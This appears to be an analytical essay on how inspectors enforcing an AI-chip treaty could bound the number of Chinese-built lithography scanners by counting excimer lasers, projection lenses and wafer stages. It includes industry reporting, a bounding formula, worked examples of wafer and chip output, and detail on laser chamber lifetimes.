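# Counting domestically built lithography scanners by their lasers, lenses and stages

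## Domestic scanners and the missing sales records

Photolithography is the step in chipmaking that transfers a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. A scanner does this by shining ultraviolet light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern at four times its final size. A lens shrinks the image onto the wafer, which is coated with light-sensitive resist. Each exposure covers a rectangle of a few square centimetres, so the scanner shifts the wafer and repeats the exposure until it has covered the whole surface. The wafer returns to the scanner for each new layer, often dozens of times, before it holds working chips.

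ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon in Japan have sold nearly all the world's advanced scanners, so a count of the scanners in a country could start with their sales records. China now also builds scanners, which do not appear in those records. This is a problem for proposals to limit AI chips by treaty, because inspectors who do not know how many scanners exist cannot rule out a chip factory they have never seen. Inspectors might be able to count parts instead. A complete scanner needs a light source, a projection lens and a wafer stage. Few firms make any of these parts, and their production records might set an upper bound on the number of finished machines.

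### The machine and its three modules

The size of the smallest feature a scanner can print depends mostly on the wavelength of its light and the numerical aperture of its lens, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses. This size is proportional to the wavelength divided by the aperture. The apertures below are typical of the best machines of each kind in ordinary production.

| Machine | Light source | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Wavelength ÷ aperture |
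|---|---|---|---|---|
| KrF | krypton fluoride excimer laser | 248 nm | 0.93 | 267 nm |
| Dry ArF | argon fluoride excimer laser | 193 nm | 0.93 | 208 nm |
| Immersion | the same laser, with water under the lens | 193 nm | 1.35 | 143 nm |
| EUV | plasma from tin droplets | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 41 nm |

In a dense row of lines separated by gaps of the same width, the physical limit on line width for one exposure is a quarter of the value in the last column. For an immersion scanner, that is about 36 nm. (The industry terms "28 nm" and "7 nm" are names for generations of chip technology, not measurements of any one feature.) Chipmakers can produce finer patterns with the same machine through multipatterning, which builds up a single layer with repeated exposures. Immersion scanners can produce chips of the 7 nm generation this way, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography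 progress*, a June 2026 essay by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The first three kinds of machine are together called deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. Air and glass absorb the light used in extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, so these machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They also have no excimer laser, so a count of excimer lasers would miss them. This gap matters less than it might for China, because export controls have kept ASML's EUV machines out of the country since 2019 and China's best chips are made with immersion scanners.

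In a DUV scanner, the excimer laser fires thousands of pulses a second. Its power limits how fast the wafer can travel under the slit of light, and its range of wavelengths has to be extremely narrow because the lens would focus even slightly different wavelengths at different depths. The projection lens is a tall barrel of glass and crystal elements, and tiny errors in their surfaces blur or displace the pattern. The wafer stage carries the wafer beneath the slit while the mask moves above it four times as fast, and the two have to stay synchronised to within nanometres through every start, stop and reversal. ASML's top immersion machines, the benchmark for domestic scanners, process 330 wafers an hour and place each layer within 2.5 nm of the one below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (August 2026).

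An integrator still has to make the modules work with each other and with the illumination optics, sensors and software. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* pointed out that a light source alone is not a scanner, referring to a Chinese start-up's trade-fair exhibit.

### Why scanners, and why the foreign ones are easy

Most plans for an AI chip treaty start with the chips and rely on the small number of places that can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says there are fewer than 20 relevant fabs, or chip factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, and only ASML makes EUV machines. Under its scheme, production stops at any fab where inspectors cannot track the output.

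That only works on fabs the inspectors know about. An undeclared fab also needs scanners, so if every scanner were accounted for, a hidden fab would have none. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to monitor the machines. AI chips stay useful for a few years, while the equipment can keep producing them for many. A country could join the agreement, build up its chip industry and then leave.

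Fleet size also limits output, especially for a country without EUV. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) cites a comparison in which a 7 nm process needs roughly 19 multipatterning masks with DUV alone and about 10 with EUV. The extra masks require more passes per wafer, so each scanner can process fewer wafers.

Counting imported machines is mostly a matter of looking up sales figures. ASML held 98.7% of the immersion market in 2024 and Nikon the remaining 1.3%, according to figures from the analysis firm TechInsights cited by the AI Futures Project. (Canon sells KrF and older types.) ASML sold 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *国产浸没式DUV光刻机开始制造，ASML股价大跌8.4%，张江高科涨停* (2026). Nikon sold 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. The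 vendors also service and upgrade machines after delivery, which requires knowing where they are. This work brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

A scanner built in Shanghai for a Shanghai fab needs no export licence and crosses no customs border, and no foreign engineer installs it. The builder and the buyer both have records, but both are state-backed Chinese firms, so in a treaty dispute the other side would want to check what they report.

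### Who builds scanners in China, and how many

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) runs the older of the two main efforts. It was founded in 2002 as the chosen integrator for a state programme to build a dry ArF scanner. The programme fell well short, and the state tried again in 2008. SMEE did better with simpler machines. It sold lithography tools for packaging, the stage at which finished chips go into their housings, and earned about $50 million from a KrF scanner in the early 2010s before dropping it for lack of interest. In 2025 it spun off the packaging business to concentrate on scanners for making chips.

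Yuliangsheng was apparently founded in 2022 and is one of a group of companies linked to Huawei, the telecoms and chip design group. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner, which the newspaper compared to an ASML model from 2008. Tom's Hardware wrote that Yuliangsheng had probably delivered three machines for testing by late 2025, but there was no official confirmation.

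In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making immersion scanners. The next day, Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group and reported that it had taken in teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE, citing one unnamed person. The Straits Times published the Reuters story as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Corporate records show that Aishengna was established in August 2023, has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital from two state-owned shareholders, and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. It has no website and has published nothing about its operations.

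The plan, according to The Information, was for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. It is unclear whether the first five have arrived. On 30 July, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five immersion systems. Two days earlier, Reuters had described the same deliveries as still to come, and in August Tom's Hardware still described the first units as "due" later in the year. DIGITIMES may have had better sources among the suppliers, but it seems likelier that it mistakenly reported five planned machines as delivered, since five was the target for the whole year. Neither Aishengna nor its customers seem to have publicly confirmed the deliveries by early December.

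An outsider counting China's domestic immersion scanners from news reports could defend any number from one to eight. The low count includes only the machine at SMIC, and the high count assumes that Yuliangsheng's three test machines and Aishengna's five are all real and all separate. The uncertainty does little harm today because the numbers are so small. ASML ships about 130 such machines a year, and the AI Futures Project, writing a month before the July reports, did not expect a domestic scanner to be in large-scale commercial use for 7 nm chips until between 2032 and 2038. That forecast covers only machines in large-scale commercial use, though, and a treaty inventory would presumably also have to include ones that work badly, since their owners can keep improving them.

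The reports also disagree about where the scanners' components come from. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*, a Ukrainian summary of The Information's story, says that most come from Chinese firms and some critical ones from Japan, and that delays at local suppliers are holding back production in 2026. Tom's Hardware says that many of the critical components come from Japan, and its wording leaves open whether the late suppliers are Japanese or Chinese. The Tom's Hardware article of 30 July is more cautious, saying that nobody outside knows which Japanese parts the machines contain, if any, though Chinese substitutes look weakest in lasers and precision optics. The origin of the parts is central to a count by component, because if the lenses or lasers are Japanese, exporters in Japan hold the records that would put an upper limit on the scanner count, and a survey of Chinese module makers would miss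 them. Wherever the parts come from, if late deliveries did cap the year's output at about five machines, module supply was already limiting scanner production.

Older machines are no easier to pin down. SMEE built a prototype of its SSA600, a dry ArF scanner for the 90 nm generation, in 2011. What happened next depends on whom one reads:

- The AI Futures Project says in one place that SMEE's sales of its 90 nm system are negligible and in another that there is no evidence it ever shipped a dry ArF machine. It also relays a Chinese chip executive's remark to the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in a fab.
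- Huxiu records that a 90 nm SMEE scanner passed its official acceptance in 2018, which is a statement about a test and not about customers.
- Tom's Hardware wrote in July 2026 that the SSA600 never reached sustained commercial sales. In August the same writer called the SSA600 series SMEE's most advanced shipping product and said it had been in mass production as of May 2025.

None of these accounts gives a number of machines. "No sustained sales" and "negligible sales" could both be true if a handful of scanners were in research lines, but not if they were in mass production in the usual sense. The August article cites no customer or shipment to support its claim of mass production. That makes the sceptical accounts more believable, but they rest on an absence of evidence from a company that discloses very little. Even less is known about SMEE's immersion model, the SSA800. A shareholder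 announced a 28 nm machine online in December 2023 and soon took the post down.

SMEE disclosed more in November 2026, when it exhibited a model of a dry scanner platform at an import fair in Shanghai. The platform comes in a KrF version and an i-line version (i-line is an older technology that uses 365 nm light from a mercury lamp). *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, names the versions as the SSC800 and SSB800 and reports that they are in volume production with over 90% of key parts made in China. *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, from the state newspaper Global Times, reports SMEE's claim that "multiple units" are at work on the production lines of leading Chinese chipmakers, with a cumulative output of more than 10 million wafers and uptime above 92%. The systems SMEE describes as fully under domestic control include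 the lenses and the twin wafer stages, but not the laser.

Those production figures are not enough to determine the number of scanners. If each machine handles 100 wafers an hour, a figure SMEE has not published, then at 92% uptime it would process about 800,000 wafers a year. Processing 10 million wafers would take about twelve machine-years, equivalent to four scanners running for three years. But a wafer passes through lithography many times. If SMEE is counting finished wafers, and each went through its scanners ten times, the same claim implies more than 120 machine-years.

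### What treaty proposals would ask of suppliers

Several authors have recognized that a chip treaty would have to cover the supply chain upstream of the fab. Their schemes differ, and none of the provisions described here uses the number of modules to calculate the number of scanners.

The earliest is in an appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker imagines an agreement under which states declare every cutting-edge AI chip and the machines that make them, with locations and unique identifiers. A state could then produce chips secretly in three ways. It could understate the output of its declared machines, add undeclared machines to a declared fab, or build an undeclared fab. To guard against undeclared machines in declared fabs, Baker suggests searching the fabs, monitoring their purchases, and continuously watching their gates for incoming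 chipmaking machines "or machine components". To guard against undeclared fabs, inspectors would monitor fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases. Where suppliers are few, inspectors might also use cameras and gate monitoring at the suppliers' sites.

Baker sketches what would be possible and expressly does not propose it as policy. The sketch is convincing for imported equipment but becomes circular with a domestic integrator. Monitoring a supplier's sales reveals undeclared scanners only if inspectors can trust that they are seeing all the sales, and under Baker's scheme they first see the components when these reach a fab, after someone has already built them.

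Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose the most far-reaching legal controls. Their draft treaty counts lithography machines as AI chip manufacturing equipment. Article VI requires the treaty's technical body to monitor chip production and its "key inputs", and to ensure that no unmonitored supply chain develops. Any transfer of such equipment, even within one country, needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Read literally, the draft would bar Aishengna from delivering a scanner for AI chip production to SMIC without American consent. It defines advanced chips as those of the 28 nm generation or better, the class that Aishengna's machines reportedly print in a single exposure.

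The draft leaves the question of how inspectors would learn of an unreported scanner to an annex that has yet to be written. The commentary on Article VI expresses confidence in monitoring because the supply chain is so narrow, and its example of a key input is the EUV machine, which only ASML makes. It briefly acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. *How to Catch a GPU* briefly states that tracking manufacturing equipment as well as chips would strengthen controls on fabs as the amount of computing power under restriction falls.

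Only the "Pause Button" paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), covers the modules. It proposes an international register of critical chipmaking equipment and components. The top tier includes EUV machines and, as a separate entry, "key optics and laser systems", with Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers as examples. Suppliers would declare what they hold and transfer, parts would carry barcodes or radio tags, and inspectors would visit suppliers as well as fabs.

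Zeiss is ASML's sole supplier of projection optics and Cymer has been an ASML subsidiary since 2013, so a register of these example companies' products would mostly duplicate the count in ASML's own records. The list is open-ended, so regulators could add Chinese laser and lens makers, but they would also have to add wafer stages, which it omits. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that "mismatched inventories" should trigger penalties, and a component count could reveal such a mismatch between lenses made and scanners declared. They do not say which inventories should match, or how many lenses a given number of scanners should account for.

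## How component totals limit the number of complete scanners

If every scanner needs one projection lens and a country has had only 28 lenses to build with, it has built at most 28 scanners, even if its integrator declares more. Lasers and wafer stages each set a limit in the same way. A complete scanner needs all three components, so the lowest of the three limits applies.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes similar bookkeeping for AI chips, called "compute accounting". A data centre registers what its chips have been doing, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. In a component count, inspectors would add up all the lenses, subtract those with a verified explanation, and work out how many scanners the rest could supply.

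### The premises

The argument starts from its safest claim, that every scanner contains all three modules. The modules must also be of the right type. A KrF laser can't be used in an immersion scanner, so a count of immersion scanners should exclude KrF lasers. If the records don't show whether a lens was meant for a dry or an immersion machine, it is safer to count it as an immersion lens. This may make the upper limit on the number of scanners too high, but the limit remains valid.

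Inspectors also need to know k, the number of modules of one kind that a scanner uses. The cautious choice is the smallest k with which a scanner could work, which may be lower than the k of the advertised design. Suppose the usual design has two wafer stages but a cruder machine could run on one. Sixty-six stages would then be enough for 33 of the usual machines or 66 of the crude ones, so the safe upper limit is 66.

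The count must also cover every source of modules. A lens can come from stock existing when the count began, new production, imports, or an older machine. Imports and salvage both matter in China's case. The AI Futures Project cites reports that China's EUV prototype contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines and others bought second-hand through networks of intermediary companies. Tom's Hardware writes that Chinese fabs have been patching up older ASML machines with grey-market parts, in case the United States bans the servicing of equipment already installed. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. Not all of them are immersion scanners, but the lenses from five that are would match the whole domestic production plan for 2026.

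The suppliers' records must include units from any second site or pilot line, not just those in the main ledger. A supplier counts a lens as accepted production only when it passes the final test, but someone could later repair a lens that failed, or fit it to a scanner that prints less well. Inspectors should therefore count rejected lenses as available unless they know that the supplier destroyed them.

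Finally, an analyst needs evidence for every module counted as going somewhere other than into a new scanner. Some modules sit in a warehouse, some replace worn parts in existing scanners, and some go abroad or into other kinds of equipment. If a supplier says it sold five lasers to a research institute, the analyst should visit the institute to check before subtracting them from the total.

### The formula

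Inspectors choose a baseline date and do the following sum for each kind of module:

- available = opening stock + accepted production + imports + salvage
- deductions = verified stock still on hand + scrap + spares + exports + other uses
- scanners allowed = (available − deductions) ÷ k, rounded down

The smallest of the three results is the upper bound on the number of scanners built since the baseline date. Inspectors can repeat the count every year by using the stock they verified at the end of one period as the opening stock of the next.

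To put an upper limit on the size of the whole fleet, inspectors have to add the scanners that already existed on the baseline date. Component records don't help count those, and any error in the opening inventory carries into the total. Vendors' records would supply most of the number for imported machines, but inspectors would have to count domestic ones in person. If a firm takes an old scanner apart for its lens, the lens is counted as salvage, and inspectors can subtract the scanner from the fleet total once they have confirmed that it was dismantled.

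### Why an unchecked deduction spoils the bound

If inspectors count the same lens twice, the limit rises by one and becomes a little less informative. But if they deduct a lens that still exists, the limit is no longer valid, because it falls below the number of scanners the country could have built.

Suppose a supplier has had 32 lenses and declares that it scrapped four. If inspectors saw the four destroyed, the upper bound on complete scanners is 28. If they have only the supplier's word, the bound is still 32, though 28 may be the best estimate. If two of the four lenses were actually in a workshop, the country could build 30 scanners, and inspectors who had reported 28 as the maximum would be wrong.

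It is easy to slip from a bound to an estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* uses the same kind of subtraction to ask how many AI chips could be in hidden data centres. It subtracts the 15.7 million chips that researchers have traced to an owner from the 20.2 million produced, leaving 4.5 million. It then reasons that much of this remainder could probably be traced too, and arrives at an approximate bound "on the order of a million". The 4.5 million is arguably a bound, although knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish which building it is in. The million is an estimate, because it also subtracts chips that nobody has traced yet.

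A careful inspectorate would publish two numbers, one using only verified deductions and one using every deduction the suppliers declare. The difference would show how much of the reassurance depends on trusting the suppliers.

### Why there is no useful lower bound

Twenty-eight unexplained lenses could be in 28 working scanners, in crates, or in prototypes that never printed a usable wafer. An integrator that lacks some other part, or cannot get the modules to work together, could accumulate lenses for years without finishing a machine. The component totals alone are therefore consistent with zero scanners, and showing that a country has at least ten requires finding that many machines.

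For the same reason, a high bound is not evidence of cheating. If the integrator declares 20 scanners and the bound is 28, nobody has confirmed where the parts for the other eight machines are, and the obvious next step is to ask to see them. A declaration of 30 against a bound of 28 is more serious, because the two figures cannot both be right. Either the lens records are incomplete or the integrator has declared machines it did not build. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to penalise this kind of mismatch between inventories.

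### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, but all the deductions are verified. Slack is the number of modules left over after the country builds as many scanners as the scarcest module allows.

| Module | Available | Deducted | k | Scanners allowed | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers | 50 | 12 | 1 | 38 | 10 lasers |
| Lenses | 32 | 4 | 1 | 28 | none |
| Stages | 76 | 10 | 2 | 33 | 10 stages |

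The country can build at most 28 complete scanners, because it has only enough lenses for that many. Building them would leave ten lasers and enough stages for five more scanners.

Suppose the laser maker has hidden ten lasers. The country then has 48 lasers instead of 38, but it can still build only 28 scanners because it has only 28 lenses. Three hidden lenses would raise the true maximum to 31, because there are already enough lasers and stages for three more scanners. An inspectorate with a limited budget should therefore check the scarcest module most closely, and it should expect a cheat to know which module that is.

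Hiding lenses works only until the slack in the other modules runs out. Five hidden lenses bring the total to 33 scanners, which uses up the stages. From there each extra scanner takes a hidden lens and two hidden stages, and from the 39th onward it takes a hidden laser too. To build 40 scanners the country needs:

- 12 hidden lenses (40 − 28)
- 14 hidden stages (80 − 66)
- 2 hidden lasers (40 − 38)

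Hiding 12 scanners takes 28 hidden modules and, more importantly, false records at three suppliers. A cheat who stops at 33 scanners needs help only from the lens maker. Going up to 38 also requires the stage maker, and going beyond 38 requires all three suppliers. Slack therefore helps a cheat, and a country that wanted to keep the option of cheating could legally build it up by making more lasers and stages than it needs.

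Each of the three limits holds independently. If the lens maker's records are accurate, 28 is a valid upper bound even if the other two firms have falsified theirs. If inspectors are confident only that at least one of the three firms is honest, but do not know which, the safe upper bound is the highest of the three limits, 38. If they are confident that at least two are honest, it is 33. The headline figure of 28 depends entirely on the lens records, so quoting it as the finding of three separate counts would overstate the evidence.

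### How many wafers one missed scanner could expose

How accurate such a count must be depends partly on how many scanners China builds. At the output planned for 2026, one missed machine would be a fifth of the total. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) relays a forecast by the bank UBS that China could reach high-volume production of immersion scanners within two to five years. If it does, a one per cent error could mean several machines by the early 2030s. Whether missing a few machines matters also depends on what a scanner can make.

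The number of advanced wafers a scanner can process in a year is its hourly throughput times its working hours, divided by the number of immersion exposures each finished wafer needs. All three inputs are uncertain, and throughput is the most uncertain.

No one has published a throughput figure for a domestic immersion scanner. *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* (Raaijmakers, 2026) argues that Chinese sources talk about precision and leave out speed because moving the wafer faster causes bubbles in the water under the lens and leaves droplets on the silicon. Raaijmakers guesses that a working Chinese machine would process only a handful of wafers an hour, and puts the threshold for commercial use at around 100. Raaijmakers is a journalist who has followed ASML's own struggles with immersion but has not seen the Chinese machine. The Financial Times likened Yuliangsheng's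 scanner to an older ASML model, the NXT:1950i, which could process 175 wafers an hour according to the trade publication Bits&Chips, but a machine can match another's resolution without coming near its speed.

No scanner runs for all 8,760 hours of the year. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* gives over 6,000 wafers a day for the latest immersion machines. That is an average of 250 an hour, or about three quarters of the 330 that the flagship can process. According to Jones (2018), in *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Intel reported roughly 75% uptime for early EUV machines. The same figure, which gives 6,570 hours a year, therefore seems a fair assumption for an unfamiliar type of scanner. Using the 92% uptime that SMEE claims for its dry scanners would raise the results by less than a quarter.

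The number of exposures depends on how the chipmaker splits up each layer. In the first 7 nm processes, which used no EUV, the densest contact layers took three rounds of exposure and etching each, as Jones describes. For the fins of the transistors, chipmakers exposed a coarse pattern and multiplied its lines by four with deposited spacers. Jones counts 83 masks for such a process in all, but many of the coarser layers can go through dry scanners. Estimates for the immersion steps alone vary:

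- In 2014 the ASML executive Martin van den Brink expected 34, as quoted in the forum thread *[ASML] Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*.
- Hans Meiling's talk at ASML's *Investor Day 2016* (2016) had 54, against 19 immersion and nine EUV steps in a process that used both. The figures come from a reader's notes on the slides in a forum thread begun by user nl, *Latest update on EUV, immersion and ASML's roadmap for 2020-2025*.
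- Chen, in *CSTIC 2023*, estimated about 80 masks for the multipatterned layers of a 5 nm process made without EUV.

ASML wanted to sell EUV machines, so it had a reason to make the alternative look laborious. Someone replying in the 2016 thread made this complaint and argued that the slides assumed the worst case for several layers. But SMIC's present process is harder than the one ASML described. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip and measured a spacing of 32.5 nm between its finest metal lines, compared with 40 nm in the first 7 nm processes. Doubling the lines of one coarse pattern is enough to reach 40 nm, but SMIC appears to have quadrupled them to reach 32.5 nm. Fifty-four is a reasonable middle value in a range of 34 to 80.

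With 6,570 working hours, one scanner could expose this many finished wafers a year:

| Throughput | 34 exposures per wafer | 54 exposures | 80 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 an hour ("a handful") | 970 | 610 | 410 |
| 100 an hour (commercially viable) | 19,000 | 12,000 | 8,200 |
| 175 an hour (NXT:1950i) | 34,000 | 21,000 | 14,000 |
| 330 an hour (ASML's best) | 64,000 | 40,000 | 27,000 |

These figures apply only if other scanners print the coarser layers. A fab with only one immersion machine would have to use it for all 83 masks and, at 100 wafers an hour, would finish about 7,900 wafers a year instead of 12,000.

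SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Missing one domestic scanner that had reached commercial speed would leave out about 1,000 wafers a month, less than 2% of that capacity. China has also bought large numbers of the imported NXT:1980Di, which Electronic Design's *ASML ships new immersion lithography platform* (2015) rates at 275 wafers an hour. At 54 exposures per wafer, each of these machines adds about 2,800 wafers a month. For now, miscounting the opening inventory of foreign machines would therefore distort the capacity estimate more than miscounting the same number of domestic ones.

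### From wafers to AI chips

If an AI chip has a single die of 650 mm², which is typical of large accelerators, about 80 whole dies fit on a 300 mm wafer. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of 0.14 for SMIC's defect density, presumably per square centimetre. If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a die, about 40% of the dies work. The actual yield may be lower. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports that four out of five of the AI dies that SMIC makes for the Chinese designer Cambricon miss their targets, and TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) forecasts low yields for large chips on SMIC's newest process. Yields of 20% to 40% give 16 to 32 good dies per wafer.

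SemiAnalysis gives a much higher figure of "millions" of Ascend dies a month from 20,000 wafers a month. That would require at least 100 good dies per wafer, more than a wafer can hold at this die size. If the figure were a yearly total, it would agree well with 16 to 32 good dies per wafer, so "month" may be a mistake.

The research group Epoch AI rates Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, at roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, so each good die counts as half an H100 in the last column below. The slow case uses the least favourable inputs and the fast case the most favourable. The case between them uses a yield of 30%.

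| Case | Wafers an hour | Exposures per wafer | Good dies per wafer | Good dies a year | H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 80 | 16 | 6,600 | 3,300 |
| Middle | 100 | 54 | 24 | 290,000 | 150,000 |
| Fast | 330 | 34 | 32 | 2 million | 1 million |

Most of this enormous range comes from throughput. If Raaijmakers is right, the domestic scanners of 2026 belong near the top row, but they could get faster. ASML's immersion platform went from 175 to 275 wafers an hour over successive models, and ASML sells upgrade packages that bring older machines of the same family up to date. If inspectors missed a slow scanner, it would remain uncounted after an upgrade raised its throughput.

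Even a slow scanner's output is large by the standards of some proposals. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring, and one slow scanner would make enough chips for about 200 clusters of roughly that size a year. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents and may miss smaller ones. The slow scanner would need three years to fill a data centre of that size, and the middle one less than a month.

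Accelerators need memory as well as logic dies, and Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. As long as that is true, using a hidden scanner to print more logic dies would mostly increase the number waiting for memory, just as extra lasers are useless without lenses. But the owner could use the scanner to make memory instead. The newest DRAM from CXMT, China's main producer, also depends on immersion multipatterning, and Tom's Hardware describes lithography as the limit on CXMT's expansion.

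### Could a hidden fab use the scanner?

In July 2026 *How to Catch a GPU* claimed that covert fabs cannot at present produce frontier AI chips, because a suitable fab is too complex and too large to build in secret, and that this will probably remain so in the coming years. If this is true, these numbers are much less urgent, because there would be no hidden fab in which to use a missed scanner. The scanner could still be used undeclared in a declared fab, where inspectors might notice the extra output, or stored until the agreement broke down.

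The paper covers the claim in only a couple of sentences and does not estimate how small a fab could be. Size looks like the weaker of its two reasons. Jones models a commercial 7 nm fab as processing 40,000 wafers a month, which would be very hard to hide, but the slow case above needs only about eight wafers a week. The middle case needs 1,000 a month, which would take a small fab rather than a laboratory.

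Complexity is a better reason, because a fab with a single immersion scanner still needs etching, deposition and inspection machines for every step, a coating track matched to the scanner, suitable resist, and engineers who can get working chips out of a process with dozens of immersion exposures. Few people in China have done that, though their number is growing. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its two most advanced processes to the rival chipmaker Hua Hong at the government's direction, so the knowledge is no longer confined to one company.

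Much also depends on what "frontier" means. If it means chips as good as Nvidia's latest, the claim is true but not very reassuring, because according to Epoch AI, China cannot make those in its declared fabs either. A treaty that limits total computing power has to account for large numbers of mediocre chips. *How to Catch a GPU* accepts that covert fabs will become feasible as the amount of computing power needed for a violation falls, but argues that they would still be easier to find than the small data centres that used their chips. That is plausible for a new building with its own power and water supply, but less so for a few extra machines inside an existing chip plant that officially makes something else.

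So the claim is probably right for now, but it justifies tolerating small errors in the count only while domestic scanners are slow. Suppose a treaty would still work with 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents a year, enough to fill one data centre of a size that satellites would probably find. In the slow case, inspectors could miss three scanners and stay just under that figure. In the middle case, a single missed scanner would add about fifteen times that many. The three hidden lenses in the worked example, an error of less than 10% in the lens count, would then allow more than 400,000 hidden H100-equivalents a year.

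## Counting excimer lasers

A DUV scanner normally has one excimer laser. The laser stands in its own cabinet, often on the floor below the cleanroom, and sends its beam to the scanner through a sealed tube. Few firms make these lasers and each laser has a serial number, which makes them easier to count. A count can still miss some, because many of the parts inside wear out and a firm that holds enough replacements can build another laser from them.

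### How the laser works

"Excimer" is short for "excited dimer", a molecule of two atoms that holds together only while it has extra energy. *Key Technologies and Applications of Excimer Laser as Light Sources in Lithography* (Jiang, 2022) explains that argon does not normally bond with fluorine, but an electrical discharge can force it to. The laser's discharge chamber contains argon, fluorine and neon. A pulse of 15 to 30 kilovolts between two electrodes, lasting some tens of nanoseconds, knocks electrons off the argon atoms. The fluorine picks up electrons, and the two combine into argon fluoride. The new molecule soon gives off its energy as 193 nm light and falls apart, so few unexcited molecules remain to absorb the light. A fan then has to clear the spent gas before the next discharge, which at 6,000 pulses a second comes less than a fifth of a millisecond later.

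Without narrowing, the gas emits light spread over several hundred picometres (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre), which is too wide a range for a scanner's lens to focus sharply. Prisms at one end of the chamber widen the beam and make its rays more nearly parallel, and a grating sends only a narrow band of wavelengths back through the gas for amplification. Jiang puts the permitted linewidth at 0.25 pm for all ArF scanners, whether dry or immersion. More advanced processes need a steadier central wavelength, with a tolerance of 0.030 pm for the 28 nm generation and 0.012 pm for 7 nm.

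Narrowing the line reduces the laser's energy, and a laser with one chamber cannot combine a very narrow line with high energy, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Photolithography using a dual-chamber light source*. Modern ArF lasers therefore have two chambers. The oscillator produces a weak pulse of very pure light, and the amplifier strengthens it. The amplifier must fire within about five nanoseconds of the pulse's arrival.

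A laser's power is its pulse energy multiplied by its repetition rate. The GT61A, an immersion laser described in Gigaphoton's *ArF Light Source targets immersion lithography tools* (2006), fires 6,000 pulses a second at 10 millijoules each, giving 60 watts. Pulses vary in strength, and a higher repetition rate evens out the exposure by averaging more of them at each point on the wafer as it passes under the slit. If the slit is 5 mm wide and the wafer moves at 0.8 metres a second, each point gets about 38 pulses at 6 kHz and 25 at 4 kHz. Rates have risen little since 2006. The GT80A, announced in Gigaphoton's *Evolutionary Immersion Lithography Lightsource Driving Lithography Performance* (2024), runs at 6.75 kHz, 12.5% faster than the GT61A.

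### Why chambers are a poor unit of count

The discharge slowly erodes the electrodes and fills the chamber with metal dust, while the ultraviolet light damages the windows, prisms, mirrors and grating. Technicians replace these parts after a set number of pulses but leave the frame (the cabinet with its control electronics and mountings) in place.

Cymer (2017), ASML's laser subsidiary, said that a laser in a high-volume fab took seven to eight months to fire 30 billion pulses, or 45 to 51 billion a year. It would fire 189 billion a year if it ran at 6 kHz without a break, but it is idle whenever the scanner is changing wafers or moving to the next exposure. The table uses 48 billion pulses a year and assumes that technicians replace both chambers at the end of their stated lives. The last three lifetimes are from Jiang, and the Cymer figures are service intervals.

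| Laser | Chamber life, billions of pulses | Chambers used per scanner per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaphoton GT61A, 2006 | 20 (oscillator), 30 (amplifier) | 4.0 |
| Cymer immersion lasers before 2017 | 30 | 3.2 |
| Cymer immersion lasers with the 2017 upgrade | 40 | 2.4 |
| Gigaphoton GT64A, later version | up to 60 | 1.6 |
| Cymer XLR 800ix | up to 120 | 0.8 |
| Cymer XLR 900ix, expected | up to 180 | 0.5 |

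The lowest figures are probably too optimistic for ordinary use because Jiang lists maximum lifetimes. When Cymer introduced the XLR 960ix in 2020, it advertised about one year between scheduled services, which would mean roughly two chambers a year.

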